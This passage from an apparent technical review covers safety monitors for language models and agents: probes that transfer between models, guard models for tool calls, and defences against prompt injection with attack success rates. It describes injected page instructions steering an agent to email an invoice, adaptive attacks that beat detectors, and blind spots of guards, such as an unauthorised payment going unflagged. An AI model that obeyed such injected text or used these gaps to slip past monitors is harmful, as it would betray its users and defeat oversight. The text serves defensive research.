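Probes trained on one model and used on the other did slightly worse in one direction and slightly better in the other, so there is no sign of a real loss. They also refused a few more of the harmless XSTest prompts, 17.2% and 17.8% compared with 15.6% for each model's own probes. But LLaDA 1.5 is just LLaDA-8B with one more pass of training, so the result is encouraging for a company installing a routine update but is little evidence of whether probes would transfer from Qwen to Llama.

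### Translating between two models

A fair test across families must first translate between the two models' coordinates. Researchers learn the translation by running the same ordinary sentences through both models and recording each pair of states. The sentences need no safety labels.

Suppose this produces a grid of numbers M and an offset b that predict the old model's state from the new one's:

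h_old ≈ M h_new + b

The old probe's score is then

w · h_old ≈ w · (M h_new + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_new + w · b

so the weights for the new model are Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives this rule and stresses that the map never sees examples of the concept. The translated probe can work only if both models encode the concept along directions that the ordinary sentences have matched up. An earlier paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), found that probes carried through a learned map beat chance on most of its datasets.

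The most thorough test so far is Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. They used six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo) and 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. Their map can rotate and reflect states but can't stretch them, and among such maps they chose the one that minimises

Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' states for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average. A probe with weights w on the first model becomes Rw on the second. The probes were the simplest kind, the average state for one class minus the average for the other.

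The table covers the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo, each of which spans two model families. The last column is the share of above-chance performance that remains after transfer, (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5), where "native" means a probe trained on the new model.

| Test | Transferred AUROC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (Anthropic's conversation data) | 0.978 | 99% |
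| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.965 | 97% |
| TruthfulQA (true and false statements) | 0.805 | 87% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 0.765 | 94% |

So unrelated models seem to represent harmful requests in compatible ways, and a probe can use that without any labelled examples from the new model. Comparing the probes by cosine similarity would have missed this too. On MATH-500, the transferred and native probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 even after translation, but the transferred probe kept about 95% of its above-chance performance.

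With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts, transferred probes caught 81.1% of the harmful ones across all 30 pairs, compared with 86.0% for native probes. This loss is more noticeable than the one in AUROC. The result also depends on the kind of probe. A logistic regression tuned to maximize performance on the old model caught only 50.7% after transfer, apparently because it relied on fine details of that model's states.

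The detector's threshold has to be set for the new setting, so an operator still needs prompts from that setting that are known to be safe. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold using harmless prompts from another dataset, the false alarm rate on XSTest rose to 31%, though native probes did almost as badly at 27%.

Maps that could stretch and shrink states predicted the old model's states from the new model's more accurately than the rigid map did. But the probes performed less well with them, with a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88 for the rigid map. Most of the variation in ordinary sentences lies along a few directions, so a flexible map can predict well while shrinking all the others, which contain some of the information the probes use.

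Transfer worked less well when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. The AUROC of a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.78 to 0.71 after transfer. Two models often differ in which prompts make them change their answers, so even with a perfect translation between them, the probe would still predict the behaviour of the model it was trained on. A probe for "this request is harmful" should therefore transfer better than a probe for "this model is about to comply".

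Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Here g(x) concatenates the model's states from every layer, and aᵢ is the i-th anchor. With 600 anchors, every model, whatever its size, produces a list of 600 angles, and rotating all its states together would not change them. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run directly on another's.

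On average, these probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance on a new model. For unsafe replies to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, AUROC fell from 94.9% on the same model to 86.4% on a new one, even when the researchers used other labelled models to choose which probe to transfer. On ToxicChat, it fell from 87.5% to 83.6%. (Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that guard.) On TruthfulQA, the average score fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, although a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the same information.

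Alpman and Altun ran this method on their own models, and it caught 40.6% of harmful XSTest prompts at a 5% false alarm rate, half as many as their rotation caught. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the gap remained when they tried more than one kind of probe.

### Is refitting so bad?

The main argument against transferring a probe between models is that training a new one takes few labelled examples. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a probe trained on the new model needed 19 labelled examples to match the transferred probe on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA, 57 on MATH-500 and at most four on XSTest. They recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available, and transferring only when the texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

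Most methods that claim to work across models need refitting for each one. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. At each of several layers, the detector finds the stored, labelled states nearest to the model's internal state for the input and counts how many are malicious, then averages the result across layers. The stored states have to come from the protected model, so protecting a new model requires running all the labelled inputs through it.

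Azov and colleagues chose settings, such as the number of neighbours and the range of layers, on Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 and could reuse them on Gemma 4 E2B. With the old threshold, F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images, and choosing a new threshold raised it to 0.79 and 0.98. The image test may be easy, because many of the malicious images were pictures of text and the harmless ones came from ordinary visual question sets. The researchers had to leave a third model, SmolVLM2, out of the search for a shared configuration because none of the candidate settings kept its false alarms low enough.

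The U-Score work by Verma and colleagues similarly used separate classifiers for text, pictures and speech, running on three different models. The method therefore works on several models, but no single trained detector was tested on more than one.

### Using one model's internal states to guard another

A company that uses a closed model can still use a probe if it runs a second, open model alongside. The open model processes the same conversation, and the probe reads the open model's states. SIREN, a text detector introduced in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can work this way.

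SIREN leaves the open model unchanged. For each layer, it averages the model's internal states over all the words and trains a small probe on the result, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. It keeps the numbers in each average that have the largest weights, which the paper calls safety neurons, and gives more influence to layers whose probes did well. A small network then combines the selected numbers from all layers into one verdict. For Qwen3-4B, this network has 14 million parameters, and training took six hours on one graphics processor.

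Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, which are guard models built from the same open models. The scores are F1 averages over seven text benchmarks, with the safe and unsafe classes weighted equally.

| Open model | SIREN | Guard built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

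SIREN was trained on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, which probably explains part of its lead. Qwen3Guard-4B still beat it on two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The choice of open model hardly mattered for SIREN, whose scores differ by only 1.1 points across two families and a more than tenfold range of sizes, but each version needed its own training.

A fairer comparison used reasoning generated by three other models: Qwen3, GLM-4 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. SIREN had not been trained on this benchmark, but it beat the ordinary guards on reasoning from all three models, by an average of 11.2 F1 points for the 8B-size models. This is direct evidence that a detector using one model's internal states can classify another model's text, including text from a family it wasn't built on.

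*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) used small frozen models in much the same way, reading a single layer. With 500 labelled examples per subject area, its classifiers often exceeded an F1 of 0.90 on finance, law and regulation, but reached only the low to mid 0.70s on subtle hate speech. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and each area.

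This design requires a second model to read everything. Jiao and colleagues estimate that SIREN needs about a quarter of the computation of a guard that writes out its verdict, but a probe on the protected model would need almost none. The design also loses the probe's main advantage, because the states show how the open model represents the conversation, and the protected model may represent it differently.

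## Can a guard trained on conversations judge an agent's tool calls?

Most of the detectors compared so far judge messages. When the invoice assistant writes to Priya, a detector receives a record like this one instead:

`send_email(to="priya@company.example", subject="Invoice due date", body="30 June")`

A guard model trained on conversations can read an agent's tool calls, but it tends to approve nearly all of them. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested the text guard Qwen3Guard 4B on six collections of trajectories (full records of agents' runs). On one of the six, it caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe runs.

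### Why an action is harder to judge than a message

A tool call can cause harm even when its text looks harmless. In an example from Jiao and Anderson, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent issues a payment. Every field, including the vendor and the amount, is correct, and no message mentions anything harmful, but the user had authorised only a review. They call this "unsafe tool use" and distinguish it from harmful content, which can be recognised from the words themselves.

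Risk can also build up over steps that are each legitimate, as in Microsoft's example of a business agent with an altered tool description. *BraveGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that operate computers, is trained on complete runs because an action's safety can depend on files the agent opened earlier or network traffic that came later. *TRACE* (2026), which compresses long runs before judging them, lists hidden triggers and gradual drift in the agent's intent among the signs a guard must find. These signs may occupy a few lines of a very long record.

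Some failures leave no call to inspect because the agent skipped a call it should have made. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran six leading models through 580 office scenarios in *Guardian Agent Bench*. For the stronger models, 52–57% of failures came from skipping a required tool call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) tests whether guard models notice obligations an agent left unfulfilled.

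The record is also structured data, with tool definitions, parameter types and nested results, and guards trained on prose have seen little of it. *TraceSafe* (Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models and seven purpose-built guards on more than 1,000 multi-step records covering 12 kinds of risk. It found that skill at handling structured data mattered more than safety training. *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, a blog post about the study (JSON is a common format for such records), puts the correlation between guard performance and structured-data skill at 0.79. With at most 20 models, that figure can't separate the effect of structured-data skill from that of general ability, which probably improves both that skill and guard performance.

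### One call, two policies

Even a guard that reads the record perfectly may not have enough to go on. The email to Priya is fine under a rule that invoice details may go only to staff, and forbidden under a rule that a manager must approve every outgoing message. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built a guard around this problem. It receives a policy p, which is a list of rules, and a record c of what happened, and it has to return the set of broken rules:

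S(p, c) = {rules in p that c shows the agent to have violated}

Small differences in a rule's wording can change whether a tool call breaks it. For example, an agent whose call fails has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

To teach this, the team made pairs of examples that differ in one respect. The difference is either in the policy (a permission, threshold or exception) or in what happened during the agent's run (for instance, whether the agent refused or went ahead). The training set has 10,939 examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules.

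After ordinary training on these examples, reinforcement learning gives the guard partial credit for incomplete answers. An exact answer earns 1 and an unreadable one −1. If the guard names the wrong set of rules, the reward before a small length penalty is

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 F_seq

where F_set is the F1 overlap between the predicted and correct sets, and F_seq is a similar score that also takes order into account. Suppose the agent broke rules 2 and 5. A guard that names only rule 2 has an overlap of 0.67 on both measures and earns 0.33. One that names rules 2, 5 and 7 earns 0.5, and one that finds no violation earns −0.5.

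On 1,000 test cases, half of them violations, AdaGuard 8B reached 89.5% accuracy and named exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases. GPT-5.2 reached 76.1% accuracy, and Qwen3Guard 4B reached 59.0%, catching 27.4% of the violations. (Qwen3Guard received the policy too, but it kept judging by its own fixed categories.)

The test cases came from the same pipeline as the training data, so another team's test is more informative. On DynaBench, which pairs interactions with written policies, AdaGuard 8B fell to 76.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 83.1%, and DynaGuard 8B, a guard built for such policies, scored 80.1%. The 0.6B version of AdaGuard fell from 82.6% to 51.4%, barely better than labeling every interaction compliant.

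### UniGuard trains on five forms of a case

While *AdaGuard* handles changes of policy, *UniGuard*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Monash University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, addresses interface shift, in which a guard trained on one interface often fails on others. For example, the same plan to leak protected data might reach a guard as a user's prompt, as a tool call many steps into an agent's trajectory, or as a message between two agents.

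The team took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and created up to five kinds of "view" of each. Prompts and replies came straight from the datasets, and a language model wrote the rest.

| View | Training examples |
|---|---|
| User prompt | 1,000 |
| Assistant reply | 496 |
| Dialogue of several turns | 1,000 |
| Trace of one agent | 3,992 |
| Trace of several agents | 1,994 |

About 71% of UniGuard's training examples are agent traces, so its results don't show that a guard trained only on conversations can judge tool calls. The tests instead vary the format of the trace or whether a written policy is present.

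The views also differ more than "one case in five forms" suggests. The language model's instructions are to write a new case without copying the source's content, while keeping the safe or unsafe label and an assigned type of failure. In the paper's example, one assistant reply leads to two traces with the same label but different harms. An agent picks a malicious tool in one, and a reviewing agent ignores a privacy flag in the other.

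### Three losses

UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and normally writes out its verdict. The team instead takes the model's final-layer states for the whole input, combines them into one vector by a weighted average, and adds a small classifier that gives the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Training minimises

L = L_class + 0.3 L_contrast + L_cal

The classification loss is the same −ln p penalty that OmniGuard uses for its verdicts. It is computed separately for each view, so a guard could keep it low by learning one set of clues for prompts and another for agent traces.

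The contrastive loss discourages that by pulling views of the same case together. For a view i and its partner j from the same case with the same label, it is

−ln [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / 0.07) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / 0.07) ]

z is a view's vector after a further learned step that scales it to length 1, so zᵢ·zⱼ is the cosine similarity of views i and j. The sum covers every other view in the training batch, including the partner. A batch has two views from each of 16 cases, so each view has one partner and 30 others. If all 31 are equally similar to view i, the loss is ln 31, or 3.43. If the partner's similarity is 0.3 higher than that of each of the others, the loss drops to 0.35.

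The calibration loss adjusts the guard's confidence. Let c be its confidence in its verdict on one view, and r the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other views of that case. The penalty is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent trace but gives the correct label only 60% on the matching prompt. The penalty on the trace is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018. With the two numbers swapped, it is 0.009. The loss penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily because an overconfident guard lets mistakes through automatically, whereas an underconfident one sends the case to a person. However, the loss can penalize the right verdict instead of the wrong one. If a guard is 95% confident in a wrong verdict on the trace and 95% confident in the right verdict on the prompt, the trace gets no penalty, because c and r are both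 0.95. The penalty on the prompt is 0.2 × 0.85², or 0.145, so this loss lowers the guard's confidence in the right verdict and leaves the classification loss to correct the wrong one.

### How much did UniGuard improve?

*UniGuard* reports F1 on ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, three benchmarks whose format or policies were absent from its training. ATBench contains agent trajectories, and PolicyGuardBench pairs trajectories with written policies.

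| Guard | Built to judge | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent trajectories | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Trajectories under a policy | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| DynaGuard 4B | Interactions under a policy | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 |
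| GPT-5.2 | General model | 66.52 | 81.79 | 76.90 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | All five views | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |

The specialist guards outscore the other guards on their own interface but usually do much worse on others. PolicyGuard's score falls from 87.59 to 7.05 when a trajectory comes without a policy. UniGuard has no such drop, and it improves on its base model by 56.57 points on ATBench, 60.52 on PolicyGuardBench and 18.26 on DynaBench, an average of 45.12. It loses an average of only 0.35 points across eight standard tests of prompts and replies.

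The ATBench result is much weaker than it looks. By Jiao and Anderson's count, 497 of the benchmark's 1,000 trajectories are unsafe. A program that flagged every trajectory would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 49.7%, so

F1 = 2 × 497 / (1,000 + 497) = 66.40%

UniGuard scores 66.40, the same as a program that flags everything would. The base model flags almost nothing, so such a program would match UniGuard's 56.57-point gain over it.

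UniGuard could get this F1 without flagging everything. A guard with precision and detection rate both at 66.4% would get the same score, and it would be useful. The paper reports neither figure for ATBench, so readers can't tell from the F1 which kind of guard UniGuard is. F1 rose to 74.95 on the 73% of trajectories where UniGuard was most confident, which suggests that it can tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones. But F1 could also rise if a larger share of those trajectories were unsafe.

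DynaBench is better evidence, because a guard that flagged everything would score 65.9 there and UniGuard scored nine points more. AgentDoG scored 65.92, almost the same as flagging everything. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baselines depend heavily on the set-up. *UniGuard* reports an F1 of 70.41 for Qwen3Guard 4B on DynaBench, while Feng and colleagues report 3.66 for the same guard.

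On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard trails GPT-5.2 by 17 points and PolicyGuard by 23. Adding training data based on the benchmark's policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score to 70.26 but barely changed the other two scores.

The contrastive loss seems to matter most for accuracy, since average F1 dropped by 20.5 points without it. Removing single-agent traces from training lowered the ATBench score by four points, while removing prompts, replies or dialogues lowered it by less than half a point each. Adding more conversations would therefore probably do little to improve a guard's judgment of tool calls. These results warrant some caution, because a version that simply flagged fewer trajectories would also have a lower F1.

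### Confidence on unfamiliar records

A guard's confidence matters when a company wants to handle clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person. To measure calibration error, the team sorted verdicts into bins by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. If a guard is 95% confident about 200 trajectories and right about 120 of them, that bin has a gap of 35 points.

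UniGuard's calibration error averaged 7.94 points over the three benchmarks, 35.41 points lower than its base model's. Every other openly available guard in the comparison had an error above 30 on at least one benchmark. AgentDoG's error was 33.62 even on ATBench, the interface it was designed for, so a good F1 score doesn't guarantee usable confidence. Removing the calibration loss hardly changed UniGuard's F1 but raised its error to between 25 and 38 points. Temperature scaling, a standard method that uses a single number to adjust confidence after training, left an average error of 18.46.

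The team chose a confidence threshold on its own development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases by itself. On ATBench, UniGuard then decided 73% of cases, and the version without the calibration loss decided 34%. Out of 1,000 trajectories, a person would have to review about 267 with UniGuard and 659 with the other version.

Low calibration error doesn't show that a guard is accurate, though. A guard that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test. A guard that flags everything with a little under 60% confidence would also match UniGuard's ATBench results, an F1 of 66.40 and a calibration error of 7.93.

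### What training on trajectories adds

AgentDoG was the strongest guard on ATBench, so the obvious alternative to UniGuard is to train a guard on trajectories alone. *AgentDoG* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats a run as a list of steps, each consisting of an action and what the agent observed afterwards. The guard should label a run unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely at any step, even if the final reply is harmless. It also labels each unsafe run with the source of the risk, how the agent went wrong and the resulting harm. For the invoice assistant, these labels might be "corrupted tool result, action without confirmation, financial harm".

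Jiao and Anderson tested it independently using macro-F1, which averages the F1 for unsafe runs and the F1 for safe ones. This measure avoids the problem with ATBench, because flagging every run there scores only 33.2. The table includes two versions of their own detector, TACIT. One was trained without any data from the benchmark being tested, and the other was trained on part of each of the six benchmarks.

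| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 8B | AgentDoG 4B | TACIT, benchmark left out | TACIT, benchmark included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 64.8 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| TraceSafe | 48.2 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 86.5 |
| ATBench | 39.8 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 |
| ASSEBench | 61.7 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 41.6 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 72.7 |
| AgentDojo | 54.8 | 41.5 | 56.2 | 76.9 |
| Average | 51.8 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 86.2 |

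(The last column covers a held-back portion of each benchmark and the others cover all of it, but the guards score about the same on both.)

AgentDoG does very well on R-Judge and ASSEBench but scores below 50 on three of the six benchmarks. Its developers generated more than 100,000 agent runs and kept about half, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the low scores. Training on agent runs evidently helps most with runs similar to those in the training data.

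TACIT has the same weakness. With some training data from every benchmark, it beats AgentDoG by a wide margin. When Jiao and Anderson left the tested benchmark out of the training data, TACIT's average fell from 86.2 to 65.7, and its score on TraceSafe fell to 48.3, no better than random guessing. A company deploying a new agent also lacks matching training data until it labels some of that agent's runs.

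### Reading the trajectory from inside a model

TACIT is an activation probe. Like SIREN, it reads the internal states of a separate open model, in this case Qwen3-4B, while that model processes the trajectory. The simplest version is a linear classifier on one layer, and the version in the table combines several layers.

An experiment on what existing guards miss prompted this attempt. Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of trajectories from *TraceSafe*. In each pair, the messages and final action are byte-for-byte identical, and only the definition of the tool that the agent calls differs. In one pair, the safe version of a login tool has parameters called "username" and "password", with descriptions. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and doesn't explain which one takes the password. The agent sends the user's password in both versions.

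On the tool pairs, three guards ranked the unsafe member higher no more often than chance. They got more than 70% right on 258 pairs that differed in openly harmful content. Yet a simple direction in the guards' middle layers ordered up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general models. As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. The direction then distinguished the edited version from the original only 54% of the time, so it isn't just detecting untidy definitions.

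The guards therefore contain the information but don't use it in their verdicts. It is less clear whether they should. Jiao and Anderson didn't rerun the agents after editing the definitions, so "unsafe" in these pairs means that the definition makes a mistake more likely, not that an agent made one. Ignoring a parameter called "p" might be a reasonable policy for a guard.

The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost at right angles. On ATBench, once what the two risks had in common was removed, a probe trained on one risk had an AUROC of 0.75–0.78 on that risk and 0.30–0.37 on the other, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on harmful messages may therefore miss the unauthorised payment even if it works perfectly on chat.

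### Stopping a call before it runs

*ATBench* (2026) labels whole completed runs, not individual steps. A guard can therefore score well on it by recognising a bad run after the agent has, for example, sent a harmful email, but to block that email it would have to judge the run before it finished.

*ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard reads the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe. *TRACES* (2026) estimates the risk of a partial run from an observer model's internal states.

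*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) put several guards into working agents and measured both attacks and ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, 27.1% of attacks across six benchmarks succeeded without a guard. ToolSafe cut this to 10.6%, AgentDoG to 13.0% and its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), to 19.1%. But with each of the three, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, and its completion rate fell below the unguarded agent's 95% confidence interval. A benchmark of recorded runs can't measure this loss, because the recording stays the same when the guard blocks a call.

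The team's own system, MAS-Guard, cut successful attacks to 4.8% and stayed above that threshold. The framework runs three separately prompted checks on a shared Gemma 4 model. Two screen for prompt injection, and the third tests whether the user's request supports an action that would change something. A written charter sets out each agent's role, permitted topics and capabilities.

The charters matter when an action looks reasonable on its own. In one education example, a request expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records. The local checks allowed the request, but the charter check blocked it because it went beyond the agent's role. Like Feng and colleagues' rules, the charter supplies information that isn't in the call. With the local checks alone, the attack success rate across the six benchmarks was 7.8%. An AI coding agent wrote the charters from each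 benchmark's documentation and a separate sample of its cases, so a company with vaguer charters should expect weaker protection.

Simpler checks can catch some mistakes. Naik and colleagues used rules to check each proposed call for invalid arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls. The checks sent corrections back to the agent and recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. They are better suited to catching a malformed email than a well-formed one addressed to the wrong person.

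### Screenshots and speech in the record

These tests are almost entirely text. All five of UniGuard's views are text, and Jiao and Anderson convert every trajectory to text before passing it to a model. Even guards for agents that work on a screen often do the same. *BraveGuard* covers computer use, but it converts each run into the input format of guards such as Qwen3Guard, which can't process images. *OS-Sentinel* (2025), for phone agents, gives its judge the actions and written descriptions of screenshots. These descriptions can lose details, as captions can. One of its settings samples only five moments across the run, so the judge would miss a dangerous tap between two of them.

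A few projects keep the images, including *MobileGrail*, the phone-agent detector described earlier. *EMBGuard* (2026), a guard for robots and other embodied agents, receives an action and a colour camera image taken just before it. Its evaluation treats each step separately, so it tests whether the guard can spot a hazard in front of the robot but not whether it can notice risk building up across steps. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) keeps complete phone and desktop runs with their screenshots, and tests whether a model can recognise private content on the screen and tell whether the agent needs it for the task.

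None of these benchmarks includes speech in the trajectory. A guard for the invoice assistant would have to find the user's permission in a recording, the disputed date in a screenshot and the recipient in a tool call, and decide whether the three are consistent.

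## Can one layer stop instructions hidden in web pages, screenshots, recordings and tool results?

If the supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to email the invoice to a stranger, that instruction enters the model's context with the rest of the page. A protection layer can try to stop this prompt injection at two points. It can scan the page for hostile instructions before the model reads it, but detectors still miss a lot of them. Or it can let the model read the page and then block any action that comes only from instructions on the page, which requires rules about who may authorise which actions. Those rules work on pictures and recordings as well as text, but they also keep agents from finishing some legitimate tasks.

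### Why the words aren't enough

A user could give the same instruction as an attacker in the same words, so a detector that receives only the words can't tell the two apart. Its false alarm rate therefore equals its detection rate on sentences that users and attackers are equally likely to write.

Detectors still catch many injections, because attackers often write things that users rarely say. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a detector made of hand-written text patterns on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic benchmarks that were not used to design it. The detector caught about 92% of the attacks that explicitly told the model to ignore earlier instructions and about 99% of those that tried to get data sent out, but only 35–45% of the subtler injections in outside content, which lacked such obvious wording.

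Pattern matching is the simplest kind of detector, and more elaborate ones do better, though not reliably. Munirathinam also tested 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught none of the injections, though it had a perfect F1 score on the project's own synthetic test. Combined with the text patterns and a third method, it reached a detection rate of 0.733 and an F1 of 0.815, which works out to 22 of the 30 injections caught and two false alarms on the 20 clean documents. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 clean pages a day would trigger about ten false alarms daily.

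A trained language model had similar trouble in a test by Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. They put DataSentinel, a classifier that withholds documents it labels malicious, in front of an agent running on GPT-5.1. Without a defence, the agent resisted 2.7% of the attacks. With DataSentinel it resisted 22.2%, and the classifier raised false alarms on 20.9% of harmless runs. DataSentinel judges each document without the user's task, so it has no way to compare what the document asks for with what the user wanted. (Kashyap and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own defence.)

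Attackers who adapt to a known detector succeed far more often. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences against injections in outside content more than half the time.

Screenshots add a step, because a system has to read the text in the image before it can judge it. SnapGuard, one of the recent detectors that Munirathinam lists, uses a screenshot's visual features instead of the page's text. Tests of agents that operate a screen give a rough idea of how much safeguards help with screenshots, and the results are much worse than for text.

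### Results by setting

Most of the detailed attack success rates for 2026 come from Anthropic.

| Setting | Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
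| Computer use, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| General benchmark by Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The Decoder reported the browser and Gray Swan results, Digital Applied (2026) the coding result, and VentureBeat the results for computer use, in which an agent works through the screen as a person would. The rows cover different models and attackers, so they don't rank the settings fairly. But none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding test, even though the same model was very unsafe in another setting. Kim and colleagues point out that computer-use agents have broad access to the system and are exposed to injections through the interface of any application they operate.

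The computer-use figures also show that one attempt is a poor test. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, so about a fifth of the cases seem to have withstood every attempt, while others failed quickly. Safeguards lowered the final rate by only about a quarter, but in an older browser test, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

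Newer models resist hidden instructions better. Coding attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, five times the rate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5 then beat it, with 2.0% against 2.6%. Anthropic lists computer use among the settings where Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. The 78.6% figure is therefore probably out of date. Other developers' models can be weaker, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in Trajectory Labs' July tests.

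A test in which no attacks succeed doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true success rate were 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successes about one time in twenty. The attacks an agent meets later may also differ from those in the test. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 an outside researcher got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed. Even so, a company would be unwise to rely only on the model to resist attacks.

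### Content may inform but not authorise

The alternative is to assume that some injections will get through to the model and to limit what they can cause. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, call the underlying failure "authority confusion": an agent treats something it has read as permission to act. Their rule is that outside content may inform the agent's reasoning but may not authorise an action that changes anything. For a proposed action a, they write

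Execute(a) ⇒ Justified(a | task and policy, history)

An action may run only if the user's task and the company's policy justify it. A web page may contain an instruction to send an email to a valid address, but neither the instruction nor the valid address justifies sending it.

To apply this rule, a layer has to track where each piece of content came from and what the user permitted. It also has to control the point at which an action takes effect. Existing systems do these jobs in different places, and most keep a detector as an extra signal.

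### Checking what a tool brings back

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, a gateway through which agents use tools and exchange messages. PRISM runs checks at ten points, from when a message arrives to when the gateway starts up. When a tool returns text, PRISM scores it with a quick pattern check, and a language model examines it if the score looks suspicious. PRISM can also clean suspicious text before the gateway stores it, so that it doesn't come back in a later step.

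PRISM can respond to a suspicious page without ending the session. It adds each finding to a risk score that fades over time. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from starting other agents. If the supplier's page looked doubtful, the invoice assistant might still read the date but lose the ability to run commands. Regardless of the score, PRISM also restricts which tools, file locations and network addresses the agent may use, and searches outgoing messages for passwords and keys.

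In a preliminary test on 80 cases, the full system blocked 95.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 13.9%. Without the separate service that enforces tool permissions, PRISM blocked 54.5% at the same false alarm rate. It looks as if the permission rules nearly doubled the protection for free, but the make-up of the test explains the gain:

| Part of the test | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
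| Suspicious content and behaviour | 24 of 26 | 5 of 21 |
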